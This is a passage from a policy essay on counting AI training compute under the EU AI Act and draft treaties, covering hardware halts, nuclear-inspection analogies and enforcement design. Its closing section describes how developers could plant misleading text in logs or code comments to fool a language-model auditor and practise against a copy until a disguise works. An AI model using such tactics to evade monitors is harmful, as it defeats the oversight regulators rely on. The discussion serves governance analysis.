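The developer could also publish the data. The compute used to generate it would then no longer count, and the total would fall to 6.8 × 10²⁴, even though the chips had finished their work before publication. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. But the exclusion sets no deadline for publication, and it is unclear what happens if the developer publishes only the batch it used.

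Estimation adds further uncertainty. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, so a developer whose true total was 1.08 × 10²⁵ could report 8.4 × 10²⁴ in good faith. An official can question that estimate because the Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, but a chip that halts automatically needs a single number.

The guidelines are also not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but it says that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

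### Other ways of counting

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, proposes a different test. A computation would count if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating standard datasets would not count, because developers can reuse them for other models. In the example above, the ten batches would count if the model in training had produced them to suit its own progress, but probably not if they were general-purpose data from another model.

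Erben and colleagues illustrate the test with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the weight updates would therefore miss about 99.8% of the computation. They count both, because the positions in each game depended on how well the program was playing at the time.

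They also suggest raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly to focus on the most advanced models. This would put the example run below the threshold under every interpretation. But it would only move the problem to larger runs, because some run will always be close to the threshold.

Some disagreements about counting need to be settled only once, because a device could then apply the chosen rule without further judgment. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in the 32-bit format counts as 6 × 10²³ under the Commission's rule but as 1.2 × 10²⁴ under the draft, which puts it over the draft's cap.

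### Where one run ends and the next begins

The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run. It counts all later development by the original developer, or by others on the developer's behalf, as part of the same model. The Commission concedes that techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model stops and another starts.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that an unrelated company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a quarter of the original, so the company does not become a provider. If it did the same work under contract for the original developer, the work would count toward the original model and raise its total to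 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips would perform the same operations on the same data in both cases, so officials would have to read the contract to know which one applied.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues depends even more on such boundaries, because its cap is 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model but only 10²³ for post-training. It defines pre-training as the stage before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation". Suppose a developer trains a model on general text for 4 × 10²³ operations, pauses for a week, and continues on medical text for 3 × 10²³. If both stages are pre-training, the total of 7 × 10²³ is permitted under supervision. If the medical text is a domain-specific adaptation, the second stage is a post-training run at three times the post-training cap. The log would include both stages in full, but the developer and the inspectors could still disagree about whether medicine is a specialised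 domain or part of general training.

The draft also includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches" in its definition of a training run. Hyperparameters are settings, such as how much the weights change at each step, that developers often choose by trial and error. If a developer tries 100 settings at 2 × 10²² FLOP each, the search takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That exceeds the cap if the search counts as one run, but if each trial counts separately, the trials need only approval and supervision. The European guidelines would probably leave out most of the failed trials, because those trials contribute only through what the engineers learn from them.

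Erben and colleagues expect this problem to grow as developers train their models continuously, which makes it harder to identify a separate training run.

### Purpose and exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose a company trains a model to interpret satellite images and sells it to a crop insurer. A year later, an army buys the same model to find vehicles. The training records are the same for both uses, so officials would have to look at contracts, funding and customers. They would also have to decide how to treat a model with both kinds of customer.

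Scher and colleagues avoid part of this question in their draft, under which any AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The same assumption would apply to a secret weapons laboratory and to a hospital that trained an oversized model on medical scans without permission. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, since a chip can check for a signed authorisation. The people who grant authorisations still have to judge each applicant's purpose.

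Scientific computing raises a similar problem. The European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that predicts the weather or plays chess normally doesn't count, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count either, although it produces text and meets both criteria, because it cannot competently do a wide range of tasks. Conversely, a model that fails the criteria may still be general-purpose if it is capable enough.

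A chip could count the operations and perhaps recognise that the output is text. To establish whether a model handles many tasks competently, people have to choose the tasks and decide what performance is good enough.

The draft agreement's compute cap has no test for how specialised a model is, so a weather model that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would appear to be banned. Scher and colleagues want to exempt safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, and admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. With an exemption, someone would have to judge how specialised each model is and notice if a developer later adapted an exempt model for general use.

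Simulations without neural networks should be easier to exempt, but some also resemble training. Weather services, for instance, run calculations backwards through an ordinary forecasting model to adjust its starting conditions to match observations. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

### Prohibited data and methods

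A chip can compare incoming data with a signed list of approved datasets, but people have to decide what goes on the list. If a treaty bans training on code for cyberattacks, for example, a security textbook is a difficult case. It may contain working attack code because defenders need to recognise it, and a model trained on the book could use that code for attack or defence.

Methods are even harder to judge. The draft agreement has a list of approved techniques, and it defines methods to include model architectures, training algorithms, ways of selecting data and "parallelism strategies". The toy run in the first section splits each layer between two chips. If the developer split each layer among four instead, someone would have to decide whether that was a new parallelism strategy. The model's mathematics would be unchanged, but a device that compares programs with approved versions would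 reject the changed program, as it would reject a bug fix.

To avoid this, the technical body that maintains the list could approve broad categories, such as tensor parallelism in general. The device would then have to check whether a program belongs to the category or rely on the developer's label. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a supervised run as evidence of forbidden research, though the method could have an innocent explanation.

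### Whether a model is dangerous

Under the EU AI Act, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on what other companies have built. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact.

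Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion weights whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after further training. That training used about 2% as much compute as the original run, so a compute counter would barely register it. They also point out that a capability may become less risky as society develops defences against it, so a model that is dangerous now could be acceptable in a few years.

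Better training methods can make a fixed compute cap too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, well under the cap, so someone has to revise it. Under their draft, the head of the technical body can change the cap immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approves it.

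### Whether a breach was deliberate

Suppose a developer has permission to train on 16,000 chips and plans to stop at 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the script meant to stop the job failed, the run would pass the draft agreement's cap about 52 minutes later, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. A developer who deliberately kept training to get a slightly better model could leave exactly the same record.

Penalties can depend on whether a violation was deliberate, negligent or accidental. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Evidence of either would come from messages, budgets, earlier warnings and interviews. Repeated accidents would also be evidence, since a company that has had the same failure three times has at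 least been careless.

Even the duty to notify the Commission depends on what a developer knows. The developer has two weeks from when the model crosses the threshold, or from when it becomes known that the model will cross it. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can usually be sure of this one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, so the duty may apply before the chips have started the main run.

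### How the proposals divide the work

All the main treaty proposals combine devices with institutions, but in different proportions. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies most on people at the start. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that could later reduce the number of inspections. A technical body would approve training runs and methods. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto that body's decisions and would have to approve challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations.

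In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) assign more of the work to the guarantee processor. They distinguish agreements in which the devices verify what chips have done from agreements in which the devices enforce rules that the parties can update. Either kind could also give an institution the power to intervene at its discretion. An international body would approve the design, oversee production, register chips and data centres, and decide which chips are powerful enough to need the devices.

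Another proposed design is for rival blocs that do not trust each other. Each bloc builds its own guarantee processor, both processors check the same activity, and the chip locks if their outputs disagree. This protects each side against a hidden flaw in the other's processor. But a disagreement could come from an attack or an ordinary bug, and the lock does not show which, so engineers from both blocs would have to find the cause.

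None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare relies on automatic devices alone. The "pause button" proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, comes closest to full automation with its FLOP caps, but it also includes licences, export controls, on-site inspectors and challenge inspections. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and four include a kill switch.

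### From a measurement to a finding in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience in deciding when measurements justify an accusation. A nuclear plant's operator declares how much material it holds, and inspectors weigh it and take samples. The declared and measured amounts rarely match exactly, because every instrument has some error. If that error can't explain the difference, inspectors ask the operator to account for it.

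If serious doubts remain, the agency's Director General reports to its 35-country Board of Governors, which decides whether the country has broken its agreement. Under the standard inspection agreement, the Board must give the country every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the country to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

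A case from Iran shows why the later steps are useful. In 2003, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian sites. Iran said they came from contaminated equipment it had bought abroad. After comparing the particles with equipment from Pakistan, the agency concluded in 2005 that the evidence largely supported this explanation. The measurement was accurate, but Iran had probably not enriched most of the particles itself. The Board still found Iran in breach of its agreement that September, because Iran had failed to declare other nuclear material and activities.

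South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it, some of it to 77%, close to the level used in weapons. The IAEA's Board of Governors expressed serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It made no formal finding of a breach. Critics have called this a double standard, while supporters can point to South Korea's cooperation. The decision depended on much more than the enrichment level.

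Scher and colleagues modelled their Executive Council on the IAEA's Board, but it would be far easier to block. Their council starts with two members and acts only by consensus. As worded, its powers would let either the United States or China refuse a challenge inspection of its own facilities. They partly compensate for this by letting both countries keep gathering their own intelligence.

A more basic difference from nuclear safeguards is time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of material that could go directly into a weapon within about a month, and allows up to a year for some less sensitive material. Its Board of Governors usually meets five times a year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 100,000 AI chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

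### Halting first or investigating first

This speed is a good reason for automatic triggers. By the time a board meets, a developer could have finished the forbidden model and copied its weights to another country. A device that halts the run at the cap prevents the model from being finished, while an investigation can only punish the developer and try to recover the copies.

An automatic trigger also makes the consequence more certain. No government has to accuse a powerful ally, and no member of a council can veto the halt. The device applies the same number to every country, which would avoid disputes like the one about South Korea. Rivals may accept limits more easily if they know the other side cannot negotiate an exception.

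But the device enforces a simpler rule than the treaty's. In the run with three totals, a gross count would reach 10²⁵ and halt the chips, although the legal total might be only 7.2 × 10²⁴. The device could apply the legal rule only if someone labeled the failed experiments in advance.

Automation also moves discretion to the people who write and update the device's rules. To limit this danger, Aarne and Petrie suggest that updates should need the consensus of designated approvers and expire after a limited time, and that a baseline set of rules should remain as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. These protections are sensible, but they require the same kind of negotiation that automatic enforcement was supposed to avoid.

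The case for automatic halts is also weaker if inspectors are already on site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once all chips are in monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. That could take minutes instead of months. But this approach would not work in a country that has expelled the inspectors, where an automatic device would be most valuable.

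A treaty could combine the two approaches by letting the trigger pause the run and also count as evidence for a later finding. The chips would first save a checkpoint, so a lawful run could continue where it stopped. DeepSeek's reported figures for V3 imply a cost of about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, pausing 16,000 chips would cost about $2.3 million for three days and about $23 million for 30 days. A large developer could afford a short pause, but a slow investigation could become a substantial penalty for a developer whose run turns out to be lawful.

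Drafters would have to specify what happens if the institution doesn't decide in time. If the pause ends automatically, a guilty country with a veto can resume training by stalling, but if the pause continues until there is a decision, a rival with a veto can stop a lawful run indefinitely. A neutral panel with a strict deadline would reduce both problems, although the parties would have to agree on its members before the first dispute.

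The treaty could also leave a margin between the threshold for reporting a run and the threshold for pausing it. For instance, chips might report a run at 10²⁵ FLOP but pause it only at 3 × 10²⁵, so that ordinary disputes about counting would not stop anyone's work. The disadvantage is that some developers would treat the higher figure as the real limit. A FLOP count is suitable for triggering a pause because its error is small and measurable. Because of their false-alarm rates, the workload detectors described earlier would be better suited to choosing where inspectors look.

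### A language model as the auditor

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could review logs on the device, which could help with questions that need interpretation. The model could read training data and program code and compare them with the developer's declaration. It could flag a dataset labelled as medical text that contains attack code, or a job labelled as a test that updates the weights. Developers might also let it read material they would never show a foreign inspector, because only its verdict would leave the building.

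The compute requirement looks manageable. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, so an auditor with seven billion weights would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to process V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. That is about 6% of the estimated compute for training V3, and processing a random 1% of the text would take only about 0.06%. But at two bytes per weight, the auditor would occupy 14 gigabytes of memory. A small guarantee processor could not easily run a model that size, so the auditor would probably have to run on the AI chip itself or on a separate trusted cluster.

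If the auditor's calculations are exactly repeatable, each party could also rerun the auditor on the same log and get the same verdict, which is not possible with human inspectors. Before using the auditor, a treaty body could test it on hundreds of past cases and publish its error rates.

But the developer writes much of what the auditor reads. A log or a code comment could contain text designed to mislead the auditor, and Scher and colleagues note that people can still craft inputs that make leading models misbehave. If the parties insist on inspecting the auditor, the developer can also practise against its own copy until it finds a disguise that works. The detectors of hidden training did worst against evaders who could study them. Because every chip would run the same auditor, a disguise that worked on one chip would probably work on all of them.

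Rival states would also have to agree on whose model to use. An American company's model might have learned American views about which research is suspicious. Each side could audit the same records with its own model and refer disagreements to people, although both models could make the same mistake.

A more capable auditor would make fewer mistakes, but it would still have only the records. In the run with three totals, it could summarize the ten batches well and identify every change between them. It could not tell from the logs whether the engineers had planned all ten from the start, whether the developer will publish the data next month, or who will buy the model. It could suggest these questions to an inspector, who can interview the engineers and ask for the emails.
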